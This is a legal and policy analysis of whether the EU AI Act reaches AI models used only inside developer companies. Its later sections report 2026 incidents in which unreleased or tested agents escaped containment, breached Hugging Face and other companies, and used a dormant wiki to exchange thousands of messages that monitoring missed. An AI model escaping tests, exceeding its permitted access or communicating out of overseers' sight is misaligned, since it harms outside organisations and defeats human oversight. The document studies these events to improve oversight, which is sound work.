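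General product law supports the view that a model used only inside the company has not been placed on the market. In its Guidelines, the European Commission says that its examples of placing on the market should be read in line with the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules. The Blue Guide describes placing on the market as a transfer, or an offer of one, between at least two parties, and normally excludes products that someone makes for their own use. A developer that gives its engineers access to its own model transfers nothing to another party.

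Legislators can also cover internal use explicitly. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. By comparison, Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) says internal models are "not obviously within the scope" of the EU's law. This concession carries some weight because Apollo goes on to argue for coverage.

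The IAPP's analysis and TNW both read the Act as not covering a model used only inside the company. TNW sees a gap in how the Act applies to the OpenAI research model chiefly responsible for a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI had never released it.

### Recital 97

The argument for coverage starts from the AI Act's *Recital 97*. If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Since a company can put a system into service for its own use, the recital seems to supply the link between internal use and placing on the market that Article 2(1)(a) lacks.

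The most detailed version of this argument is by Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, which revises the earlier analysis for Apollo Research. It runs as follows:

1. The models that companies keep in-house are often their most capable ones, and these are general-purpose models.
2. A model can do little by itself. To write software or run experiments, it needs an interface, access to code and computers, and permission to use them. Once it has these, it is part of a system.
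3. The company puts the system into service when it gives its staff access.
4. Under recital 97, the model then counts as placed on the market.

One of Pistillo's examples of such a system is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent built on the company's Gemini models. Google used it to improve its data centres, its chip design and the training of the Gemini models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) makes a similar argument and concludes that the Act would cover most general-purpose models that companies use internally for real work, but it describes key boundaries as untested.

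Few companies would dispute that a coding assistant with access to their software is an AI system. Pistillo accepts that the Act would not cover a model that isn't part of a working system, such as one that researchers only run in experiments, until the model is released.

It is harder to say when a company puts a system into service. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can move gradually from experimental use to everyday reliance, without a moment that clearly counts as deployment. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6. Late in training, the company gave staff several snapshots of the model for provisional use, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". Any of several dates could be the day Anthropic put the model into service.

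The most serious doubt concerns the legal weight of recital 97. Pistillo relies on a Court of Justice judgment that a recital "may cast light on the interpretation" of a rule. But Pistillo also cites a line of cases under which a recital cannot override an article, and uses it to reject a reading of recital 109 that would help companies. A company's lawyers could use the same cases against recital 97, arguing that it adds something to "placing on the market" that the article leaves out, rather than explaining the term.

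The Commission could reply that Article 3(10) covers supply for "use", even free of charge, and that Article 3(11) treats giving a system to one's own staff as a form of "supply". On that reading, the recital only spells out what the definition already allows. This argument is reasonable, but the company's is stronger on wording alone, because the drafters included "for own use" in Article 3(11) and not in Article 3(10).

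Pistillo also considers an argument that does not rely on the recital. The Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's 2023 regulation on deforestation-free products includes in it goods for use in a trader's own business. If commercial activity has the same meaning in the AI Act, supplying a model to one's own staff could be placing it on the market. Pistillo doubts that this fits the natural meaning of "placing on the market", since it would leave almost no difference between that and "putting into service".

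The Act's purpose gives the Commission a stronger argument. Pistillo warns of a distortion if the Act covered internal systems built on narrow, less capable models but left out the general-purpose models that could do the most harm. A company could answer that the Act would still cover the system built on the model, but that would not help the AI Office much, because the rules on systems include no duty to notify the Commission of training compute or to assess systemic risk.

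### Purely internal processes

Recital 97 goes on to state that the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The drafters would hardly have needed this exemption if they had thought no internal use could fall under the Act.

The next sentence qualifies the exemption. Because of their potential harm, systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations under this Regulation".

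Taken literally, "always" would cover a systemic-risk model that sits unused on a company's servers. That reading is hard to reconcile with an earlier sentence of the same recital, under which providers' duties should apply once their models are on the market. A company could also argue that no obligation is "relevant" to a model it never supplied to anyone.

In a Q&A that predates the Guidelines, the European Commission took a middle position. It said that a model counts as placed on the market if the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, unless three conditions all hold: the model is used only for inessential internal processes, those processes do not affect people's rights, and the model is not a systemic-risk model. On this reading, the word "always" removes the exemption for systemic-risk models, but the company must still have put a system into service.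 A note-taking tool for staff in Dublin would meet that requirement if it ran on Model B.

The Guidelines' examples of placing on the market include a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to something the company offers to others or affects people's rights in the EU. This example does not mention a system. It also goes further than the recital, which exempts some internal uses but does not say that all others count as placing a model on the market.

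The Guidelines' passages on placing on the market repeat the recital's rule about models built into systems, but omit the Q&A's separate condition for systemic-risk models. The Guidelines do not contradict the Q&A, so the Commission probably still holds that earlier view. But a company could argue that it was entitled to rely on the Guidelines, which are later and more formal.

In a September 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare, Andrš starts from the Hugging Face incident and treats the question as especially important if AI systems come to build their own successors, because companies often use the models that do such work only internally. Andrš warns that companies cannot assume they are outside the Act, which is a weaker claim than saying the Act covers them. Recital 97 is enough to support the warning, though a court might eventually side with a company.

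### The exemptions for research

A company that uses a model only for research can also cite Articles 2(6), 2(8) and 3(63), each of which excludes some kind of research.

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development work on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Model B's pre-training fits this description. But the European Commission does not treat the exclusion as absolute. It notes in its Q&A that some duties, including notification, concern the development phase, and that Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development.

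Pistillo argues that the exclusion in Article 2(8) ends on the first day of real use, whether inside or outside the company. Recital 25 supports this for systems, because it requires compliance when research leads a company to put a system into service. For models, the answer again depends on recital 97.

The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported in September that it was unclear how this limit applied to a model that escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. Lawmakers and legal experts were debating whether the Act needed an update to cover technology still in testing.

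Article 3(63) could help a company more. It excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before it is placed on the market. A company that never releases a model could argue that the model stays in that phase for as long as its researchers use it. The model would then not be a general-purpose model, so it could not be a systemic-risk model either, and the word "always" in recital 97 would not apply to it.

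The recital's version of this exclusion is narrower because it covers only models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A model that also drafts contracts or answers customers' emails would not qualify. Both versions apply only before a model is placed on the market, so neither applies if putting a system into service already counts as placing the model on the market.

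Article 2(6) exempts models and systems from the whole Act if they were "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo considers this exemption narrow. Model B would not qualify if its developer trained it for sale. A company that trained a model from the start only to do AI research would have a better claim, but would have to show that the research was scientific.

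The Act does not define scientific research, though recital 25 contrasts it with product-oriented research. Pistillo looks for guidance in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, in controlled conditions, while product-oriented research includes work to scale up production. By analogy, scientific research in AI might include "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so they can study it. Work to make the next commercial model more capable or cheaper to train would be product-oriented.

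Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific but not small, and the EU's data protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. If a court adopted that description, much of what an AI company's researchers do could count as scientific. The word "sole" would still be an obstacle for any company whose research feeds into its products.

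A company might also claim the exemption for a system but not for the model inside it. For example, it might build a research agent on Model B and use the agent only for scientific work. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", so the agent might qualify even though the model does not. The company could then argue that it has put no system into service within the meaning of the Act, so recital 97 would not apply to the model. This argument would fail if the agent also helped to develop products. Pistillo leaves open how Article 2(6) treats an exempt system built on a model that is not exempt.

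### A duty that depends on a plan

The duty to notify falls on providers, and a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market. The notification for Model B is due in January, but its developer does not place it on the market until 1 October. On a literal reading of the Act, the developer becomes a provider only on that date and has no duty to notify before then.

That reading would make the early deadline almost useless, because the words "it becomes known that it will be met" would apply only to unusual cases, such as an update that will push a model already on sale above the threshold. The reading would also conflict with recital 112, which explains why a provider can know before training ends that its model will cross the threshold.

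The European Commission avoids this result in its Q&A by applying the duty to "models intended for, but prior to, the placing on the market". Its *General FAQ* likewise refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". On this view, the company must notify in January because it plans to release the model in October.

A plan to release a model is a much less certain basis for a legal duty than a compute figure, because some developers may train a model first and decide later whether to sell it. In the Guidelines, the Commission considers what a provider can reasonably foresee about compute, but not about release. The sensible extension would be to make a company notify if a release is reasonably likely, though no text requires this.

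A developer may also change its plans. If Model B's developer notifies in January and cancels the release in September, it has complied, and the AI Office keeps a filing about a model that never reaches the market. Deciding late to release a model causes more trouble. Suppose the developer trains Model B purely as a research tool and decides on 10 September to sell it. If the Act does not cover the earlier internal use, the two-week notification period runs from 10 September to 24 September, one week before release. The Commission would get eight months' less notice, though the company would have broken no rule.

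Outsiders could not easily check a company's claim that it had no plan to release a model, because the evidence would be in budgets, board minutes and product plans that officials would have to ask for. A company that had reserved sales staff and customer-support capacity in January would struggle to defend that claim. A company that sells a new model every few months would also have to explain why it had not planned to sell this one.

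If recital 97 does cover internal use, the company's commercial plans matter less. It would be enough that the developer planned in January to use the model in a system for its own staff in the EU.

### Four versions of Model B

The table applies these arguments to Model B. In the last three versions, the developer decided before training never to sell the model. If the developer still had plans in January to release it in the EU, it had to notify the Commission by 24 January, even if it later dropped those plans.

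| How the company uses Model B | Is notification due? | How firmly the text supports this | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internally from May, then released in the EU on 1 October | Yes, by 24 January | Firmly | Little is left to settle |
| Never released, used only by researchers outside the EU | Probably not | Fairly firmly | An amendment, if legislators want to cover it |
| Never released, used to train a model sold in the EU | Probably, on the Commission's reading | Weakly: one example in the Guidelines | Clearer Guidelines, then a court ruling |
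| Never released, used by staff in the EU | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Moderately: recital 97 and the Guidelines | A court ruling on the effect of recital 97 |

A developer that uses a model internally before releasing it has to notify the Commission because it plans to sell the model, even if it rejects every argument that the Act covers internal use. Its only defence would be that nobody is a provider before release, and a court is unlikely to accept that interpretation because it would leave the early deadline with little effect.

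If the developer releases Model B only outside the EU, a customer in the United States might still build it into a product and sell that product in the EU. The European Commission then treats the model as placed on the EU market and its developer as the provider, unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU. In that case, the customer becomes the provider. A developer that wants to avoid the duty by releasing a model abroad therefore has to state the exclusion openly, for example in its licence terms.

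A model used only by researchers outside the EU is the hardest case to bring under the Act, because the developer supplies nothing on the EU market. Recital 97 does not change this. Putting a system into service for one's own use means use in the EU, and these researchers work in California. The recital also says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations, but that does not remove the need for a connection to the EU. The Act applies to companies in other countries only through what they do on the EU market or what reaches the EU.

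The results of the research may well reach the EU. Pistillo discusses a foreign company that uses an internal system to automate AI research and shares the output with staff in Europe. Under Article 2(1)(c), the Act can apply to a system whose output people use in the EU. But that provision concerns systems, and it does not make the model inside the system count as placed on the market. So the company might have duties for its research agent without having to notify the Commission of Model B.

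This conclusion would be weaker in two cases. First, if the researchers used Model B to study European customers' private conversations, the Commission could argue that this affected the rights of people in the EU. Second, if the researchers were in California but the model ran on chips in Sweden, it would be unclear where the use took place. Pistillo notes that it remains uncertain how courts will interpret "in the Union".

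Suppose the same researchers use Model B to write training text for Model C, which the company sells in the EU. Under the distillation exclusion, the compute used to train Model B does not count towards Model C's total, so the Commission would not learn how large Model B is from a notification for Model C.

The Commission could rely on its example of internal processes that are essential for providing a product. The recital's test is whether the process, rather than the model, is essential. Training Model C is clearly essential for selling it, and Model B does part of that training. The research exemptions would not help the developer, because developing a commercial model is product-oriented research.

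The developer has two good answers. The first is that "providing" a product refers to running it, as when a company uses an in-house model to check customers' requests, and not to work that ended months before the first sale. The second is that only Model C reached the EU market, while Model B never left California. The Guidelines do not address either point. Their example uses the phrase "in the Union" only in connection with people's rights, but placing a model on the market triggers the Act only if that market is the EU market.

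The Commission's case is strongest if Model B wrote most of Model C's training data or graded Model C's answers throughout training, and weaker if Model B only helped engineers fix software they could have fixed themselves. On the Commission's reading, a company that knows in January that it will use Model B to write the data or grade the answers in this way should notify by 24 January. If it decides later, the two weeks would presumably start with that decision.

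**Used by staff in the EU.** Suppose the developer gives 200 engineers in Paris a coding assistant that runs on Model B. The assistant is an AI system that the developer has supplied for its own use in the EU, so Model B counts as placed on the market under Recital 97. The Commission repeats this in the Guidelines. The exemption for inessential internal processes does not apply, because Model B is a systemic-risk model. If the developer knew in January that it would give the engineers access, its notification was due by 24 January.

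This version gives the Commission its best case among those in which Model B is never released. A court could still hold that a recital cannot extend Article 2(1)(a) to models that companies merely put into service. The developer could also argue that the engineers use the model for development before any placing on the market, which would exclude it from the definition in Article 3(63). That argument would be much weaker if the Paris office also used Model B to rank job applicants, because ranking them affects people's rights and the Guidelines expressly mention internal processes that do so.

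A company could avoid the question by blocking access to the model from its European offices. Those offices would lose some productivity, but researchers elsewhere could keep using the model for the same work. Whether the Commission learns of the model could therefore depend on where a few hundred employees work, which has little to do with how dangerous the model is.

### Who could settle it

The Commission could clarify its position without a new law. It has promised to update the Guidelines, and it could show companies what it expects by including an example about a staff assistant or a model that writes training data. Only the Court of Justice could rule on whether the Commission's position is correct, and it could do so only if a case came before it.

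Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to create one by designating an unreleased model that nobody had notified, or by fining the developer, who could then challenge the decision. The Commission might first have to find out how much compute the model took and who uses it. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need such facts to show that a law applies, but may lack the authority to demand them until they have shown that it does. Their main example is a proposed US law.

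The problem is milder in the EU, because the leading developers already sell other models there and the AI Office can write to them as providers. If the Office asked about Model B, a developer could still reply that it is not the provider of that model.

A cautious company might notify to avoid the dispute, but one that believes it is outside the Act has reason to hesitate. The filing is short, but it would invite the Commission to treat the model as a systemic-risk model, with the duties to assess its risks and protect its weights. For a signatory of the Code, notifying would also start the four-week period for confirming a Framework.

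Legislators could remove most of the doubt by adding "putting into service" to the part of Article 2(1)(a) that concerns models and to the definition of a provider. Pistillo speculates that they may have left the words out because they thought recital 97 made them unnecessary. Those changes would clearly bring the coding assistant's model in Paris under the Act. They would cover the researchers in California only if legislators also dropped the requirement that the use take place in the EU.

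## What regulators learned when unreleased models caused incidents

Several times in 2026, AI models that companies were still training or testing got into outside organisations' systems. In the best-known case, a model that OpenAI used only for internal research played the largest confirmed role. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such a model, but the incidents also raise the question of how much the AI Office knew about these models and who told it.

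There is no public record of whether any company had notified the Commission of the models involved, since the Commission does not appear to have published its list of systemic-risk models. Outsiders have only the statements that companies and officials made afterwards.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face is an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and caused the breach, Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

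In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) identify GPT-5.6 Sol and "a powerful, unreleased model" as the models behind the agents. In a later technical report on the breach, which Andrš quotes, OpenAI attributed the "broadest confirmed role in the incident" to an "internal-only research model".

OpenAI informed the AI Office, but it is unclear when. On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Hugging Face had already made the breach public on 16 July, so the officials presumably meant that OpenAI told them before its own announcement on 21 July.

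Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who was a lead negotiator on the Act, gave a different account, complaining that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported the criticism in August (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI may have told a few officials shortly before its announcement, while Parliament and everyone else learned from the blog post. The officials knew first-hand what they had received, so their account is probably the better evidence of what the AI Office knew. But they spoke two days before their new powers took effect, when they had an interest in seeming well informed. They also did not say when OpenAI had told them, so outsiders cannot check whether the company met the Code's five-day limit for reporting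 a serious cybersecurity breach.

Benifei's complaint has merit even if the officials were right. Hugging Face discovered the breach, and OpenAI traced it to its own models. The AI Office relied on OpenAI to tell it whose models were responsible, and until 2 August it had no power to make the company disclose more than it volunteered.

### Anthropic and Google

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. The officials' 31 July statement also covers this case, so Anthropic had apparently told the Commission before it told the public. The officials said both companies would send more information and the Commission would consider whether to "follow up more formally".

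Google made a similar announcement on 18 September. One of its Gemini models had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, after misidentifying them as part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

These cases show that early contact between companies and regulators can encourage voluntary disclosure. Anthropic came forward even though it could have argued that the Act did not cover its tests. But a company can disclose only incidents it has noticed, and two other OpenAI incidents came to light in a different way.

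### Incidents that outsiders revealed

The first incident involved RubyGems, a public registry of software written in the Ruby programming language. The site accepted no new accounts for four days in mid-May and deleted over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). Four months later, on 11 September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had been active there.

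OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said they did so to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to gather public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. The company is still investigating what its agents did during training.

A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Soares treats this as a failure to file a report the Act required. Euractiv is more cautious, because the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Euractiv suggests OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly, since it did report the much more serious Hugging Face breach.

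In the second incident, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it for two months to exchange messages, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. Its leadership had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited by TNW.

Two days after OpenAI's confirmation, the Commission said it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when (Fortune (2026)). Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported this incident. The Commission's confirmation is stronger evidence than Euractiv's account because a named spokesperson gave it to several news outlets. However, it does not show that OpenAI filed the report before the researchers published their findings.

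The spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. OpenAI called the wiki incident a case of misalignment, meaning the models had acted in ways nobody intended, and said the industry lacked a standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts part of this defence. OpenAI had signed a reporting standard, the Code, but a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit any of its categories.

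On 16 September, OpenAI published an internal framework for reporting misalignment faster and disclosed further cases. Members of the European Parliament wanted more and urged the AI Office to use its new powers instead of letting companies report on themselves, according to Benton (2026).

The dates for the four main cases compare as follows:

| Incident | How the public learned which company was responsible | What the AI Office had received |
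|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | Independent researchers, 11 September | No formal report as of 18 September |
| German wiki, spring | Outside researchers; OpenAI confirmed on 5 September | A report by 7 September, arrival date undisclosed |
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI, 21 July | Information from OpenAI before its announcement, according to officials |
| Three companies, disclosed in July | Anthropic, 30 July | Information from Anthropic before its announcement, according to officials |

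The AI Office seems to have learned early of incidents that companies chose to make public, but there is no sign that it did in the two cases that outsiders revealed. Four cases are too few to prove much, and nobody knows how many incidents have gone undetected. According to the European Commission, the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies had lost control of models, and its experts raised the concern that many incidents may go unreported.

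### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI twice paused work on its most advanced models. After the Hugging Face breach, it stopped development and testing for two weeks, increased security and tightened monitoring, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). It paused again in September because a research model had gained limited internet access, as OpenAI described in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

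Regulators could easily miss an event like the September case. If the model did no harm with its internet access, OpenAI would have had no fixed deadline for telling the AI Office. But when a company halts its most important work for safety reasons, regulators would want to know what it has learned about its models.

### One set of information requests or two

On 24 August, the AI Office stopped relying on voluntary information and sent its first formal requests. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, remarks that their title, "Simple request for information", made them sound less serious than they were. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September. The requests are a preliminary step, after which the Commission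 may open a formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

Soares lists three topics: how providers secure their models, whether they allow independent external testing, and how they monitor models after release. Separately, the Commission pressed companies that had not published a summary of their training data.

In a speech on 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told the scientific panel that the first information requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the requests concerned "security, external evaluation and monitoring how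 models are used".

On the day of the Dublin speech, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacks. According to Bot Mutiny's detailed account of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent the two companies requests about the two incidents after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient. These seem to be a second round of requests.

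Virkkunen was almost certainly describing the August requests. The three topics are the same, and Virkkunen called them the first requests. Euronews also reported a sequence of events that fits August, in which the companies briefed the Commission in July, the AI Office found their documents lacking, and it then made formal requests as soon as it had the power. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute cited an MLex report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among the recipients.

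In an interview reported in early September, Virkkunen said that some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)). OpenAI and Anthropic had been in talks with the Commission since July, so the Commission might have left them out in August and sent them requests later, but the MLex report makes this unlikely. The AI Office may still have sent them additional questions about the incidents, though nothing public confirms this.

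If there was only one set of requests, the AI Office has asked more than 30 companies about their safety practices, and reports of an investigation into two of them may overstate what it has done so far. Bot Mutiny points out that Euronews reported no finding that either company had broken the Act.

Bot Mutiny's account does not include either company's response to the requests. The Next Web reported that when enforcement began in August, an OpenAI executive said the company had "collaborated closely" with the Commission on implementing the Act, and Google said it remained dedicated to meeting all applicable rules.

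Security is the most useful of the three topics for learning about unreleased models, because containment matters most while a company is still testing. To answer the security question honestly, a company has to describe how it isolates models that no customer has seen. Questions about monitoring after release are much less likely to reveal internal use. As publicly described, the requests do not call for a list of unreleased models or an explanation of what staff do with them, though the full questions might.

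### Whether the incidents were reportable

Despite the AI Office's requests, the Act may not cover these incidents, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service.

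In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, Küsters also concludes that Article 2(8) probably puts the July breach outside the Act's reporting rules.

The exclusion fits the internal research model, which OpenAI had never put on the market, but is hard to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out that Sol is a released product available in Europe, so OpenAI has duties to secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission treats all of a provider's versions from one large pre-training run as the same model, so on its reading, it would not help OpenAI to argue that it was testing a different version from the one customers use.

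In an October Lawfare article, Herbosch and Hannes Bastians argue that OpenAI's July incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

The July breach shows how much the duty to report an incident could depend on luck. The test involved a released model and led to a real breach at another company, which also affected customers in the EU. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it owed the AI Office no report because no model on the EU market was involved. If both models had escaped but done no measurable harm, there might have been no "serious incident" to report, even if the Act covered both of them.

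A third possibility is that the company never notices the incident. TNW observes that none of the monitoring in place caught the agents on the German wiki, and a duty to report cannot help with one the company does not know about.

The Commission's position lies between Scannell's and full coverage of testing. An anonymous official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

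This is a sensible way to decide which incidents deserve attention, but it is hard to find in the text of the Act. An escape does not place a model on the market, and a system is put into service only when it is supplied to someone. The Commission's best textual argument may be that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. A company would answer that it had planned a contained test, and that a failure of containment did not make it a real-world test. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers when a company is still testing a model.

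The official's position also seems to conflict with the Commission's statement to Soares in September that providers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. The two statements are compatible if the duties exist during testing but the Commission does not enforce them until something goes wrong. In that case, the AI Office is unlikely to act against a company that neglects its duties during testing unless a model gets out.

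If the Act covered an unreleased model only once it broke into someone's systems, the AI Office would have no right to hear about the model in advance, which would defeat the purpose of notification. The Commission could use the escape to justify demanding an incident report, but nobody can foresee an escape when planning a training run.

### What a notification could have told the AI Office

Whether OpenAI had to notify the Commission about its research model depends on facts that are not public. The model may have come from a pre-training run that OpenAI had already told the Commission about, and the company may or may not have planned to sell it.

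Suppose the model had a pre-training run of its own, OpenAI planned from the start to sell it, and the company filed on time. The AI Office would have known from the compute estimate that a very large model was coming. The filing would not have had to mention cybersecurity tests, what the model could reach from its test environment, or which safeguards OpenAI would switch off. OpenAI might not have decided any of this when training began.

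The AI Office also could not have identified the dangerous test from the compute estimate. Dozens of models may exceed the threshold, and the estimate is the same whether a company plans to have the model attack practice targets or answer customers' emails. To prevent the breach, officials would have had to ask what OpenAI planned to do with the model and then examine the test environment closely enough to find its weakness. In July they could not have compelled OpenAI to answer or to allow the examination.

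A notification would have been more useful after the breach. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. If the AI Office had received notifications for recent models from the leading developers, officials could have called each company the same day to ask whether it was running cybersecurity tests with an unreleased model. They might have identified OpenAI before 21 July. This might not have worked, because the attacker could have been a criminal using a publicly available model, and a company could have declined to answer.

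The officials knew whom to call, since the leading developers are well known. But they would have learned from a notification that a particular model existed, and could have asked about it by name. A developer can more easily evade a general question about its testing than a question about a model it has reported.

OpenAI has signed the Code, so a Model Report for GPT-5.6 Sol should describe in general terms how OpenAI's more advanced models might differ from it. Depending on when OpenAI submitted such a report, officials could have learned from it that a stronger model was in development, and perhaps what OpenAI expected that model to be able to do.

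A notification would have helped least in the RubyGems and German wiki incidents. The AI Office could have learned from it in the spring that OpenAI was training a large model, but not that agents had left their training environment. In May, RubyGems, a software registry, was dealing with malicious files and many other problems, and had no reason to contact the AI Office. Nothing would have led the AI Office to connect those problems with a compute estimate in its files.

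## Ways to show regulators internal use

Anyone can study a released model by using it. Kwon and Casper point out that outsiders have nothing comparable to observe when a company keeps a model for its own staff. Regulators therefore know only what the company or someone inside it tells them. The Commission could learn more by rewriting its Guidelines, asking companies different questions, or persuading legislators to change the Act.

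### Clearer Guidelines

The Commission could revise its Guidelines to say that a model counts as placed on the market once a company's staff in the EU use it for their work. If Model B's developer planned to use the model this way without releasing it, the developer would then know that it had to notify the Commission by 24 January. The revision needs no legislation. Filing would cost the developer very little, though the duties that come with systemic-risk status would cost much more.

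New Guidelines would also have to settle when exempt development work ends and what counts as scientific research, which Apollo Research describes as open questions. A broad reading of scientific research might exempt much of the work done in a developer's research department.

The AI Office would still receive only a compute estimate and a description of the method, and only once per model. A court could reject the Commission's reading, and that reading would probably still not cover a model used only by researchers in California.

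### More fields in the notification

Companies could also be asked to state in the notification what they plan to use the model for, whether they intend to release it, and when staff first used it or will first use it. Model A's developer could provide all of this in July. Model B's developer could describe its plans in January, but it will have no working model until late April, so it would have to send the actual date of first use later.

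The AI Office could immediately add these fields to its practical guidance if they were optional. To make them compulsory, legislators would probably have to amend Article 52(1), which covers only the information needed to show that a model meets the condition. Optional fields could still help, because officials could ask about internal use if a provider left them blank.

Filling in the fields would take a company perhaps an hour. But if the company had no duty to update its notification, the AI Office could still have a January statement that Model B was for customers long after the company had decided to keep the model in-house. The fields also would not show how closely anyone supervises the model.

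### A report at first internal use

Signatories of the Code must send the AI Office a Model Report when they release a model. A revised Code could instead require the report when staff start using the model. For Model B, that would move the report from October to early May, and the AI Office would receive it even if the company later cancelled the release.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose what such a report could contain. Their questions include:

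- **Capabilities:** how the model is related to released ones, how it scores on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal inference compute it uses.
- **Usage:** which tasks it performs, whether it works without human direction for seconds or for days, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.
- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors the model, and whether it has tested if the model can fool the monitors.
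- **Governance:** which uses the company prohibits, who has access, and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

Several of these questions call for figures, which Measure 7.1 of the Code does not require. If an official read that Model B worked unsupervised for days and that experts reviewed a tenth of its changes to training code, they would know what to examine next.

The proposal covers any model that performs "privileged tasks", such as AI research, model evaluation or writing training data, even if customers can use it too. It would therefore cover the in-house model that wrote Model A's training text, whatever the company planned to do with that model, but not a model that staff used only to draft contracts.

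The Commission could revise the Code without new legislation, but companies could decline to sign the new version. Meta and the leading Chinese developers have not signed the current one. Companies would also still write their own reports. Moses (2026) complains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that companies' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and omit important information. That is one commentator's judgement, but OpenAI's leadership knew about the German wiki incident for weeks before the public did.

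### Information requests

The AI Office could already ask companies many of the same questions, using its power to request information. For example, it could ask the leading developers every three months which models above the threshold their staff use, and since when. Companies that have not signed the Code would have to answer too, and the Commission could fine them for a false answer.

The main legal obstacle is that a company may argue it is not the provider of a model it has never released. Officials could avoid much of this dispute by asking about a model it has released. The developer has to document how it trained and tested that model, so officials could ask which in-house models wrote the training data or graded the safety tests. These questions would miss an internal model that played no part in making a product, such as one that staff used only to look for security flaws.

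This option requires little from companies beyond the time to answer. Officials would have to write precise questions, read the answers and notice what was missing.

### Embedded evaluations

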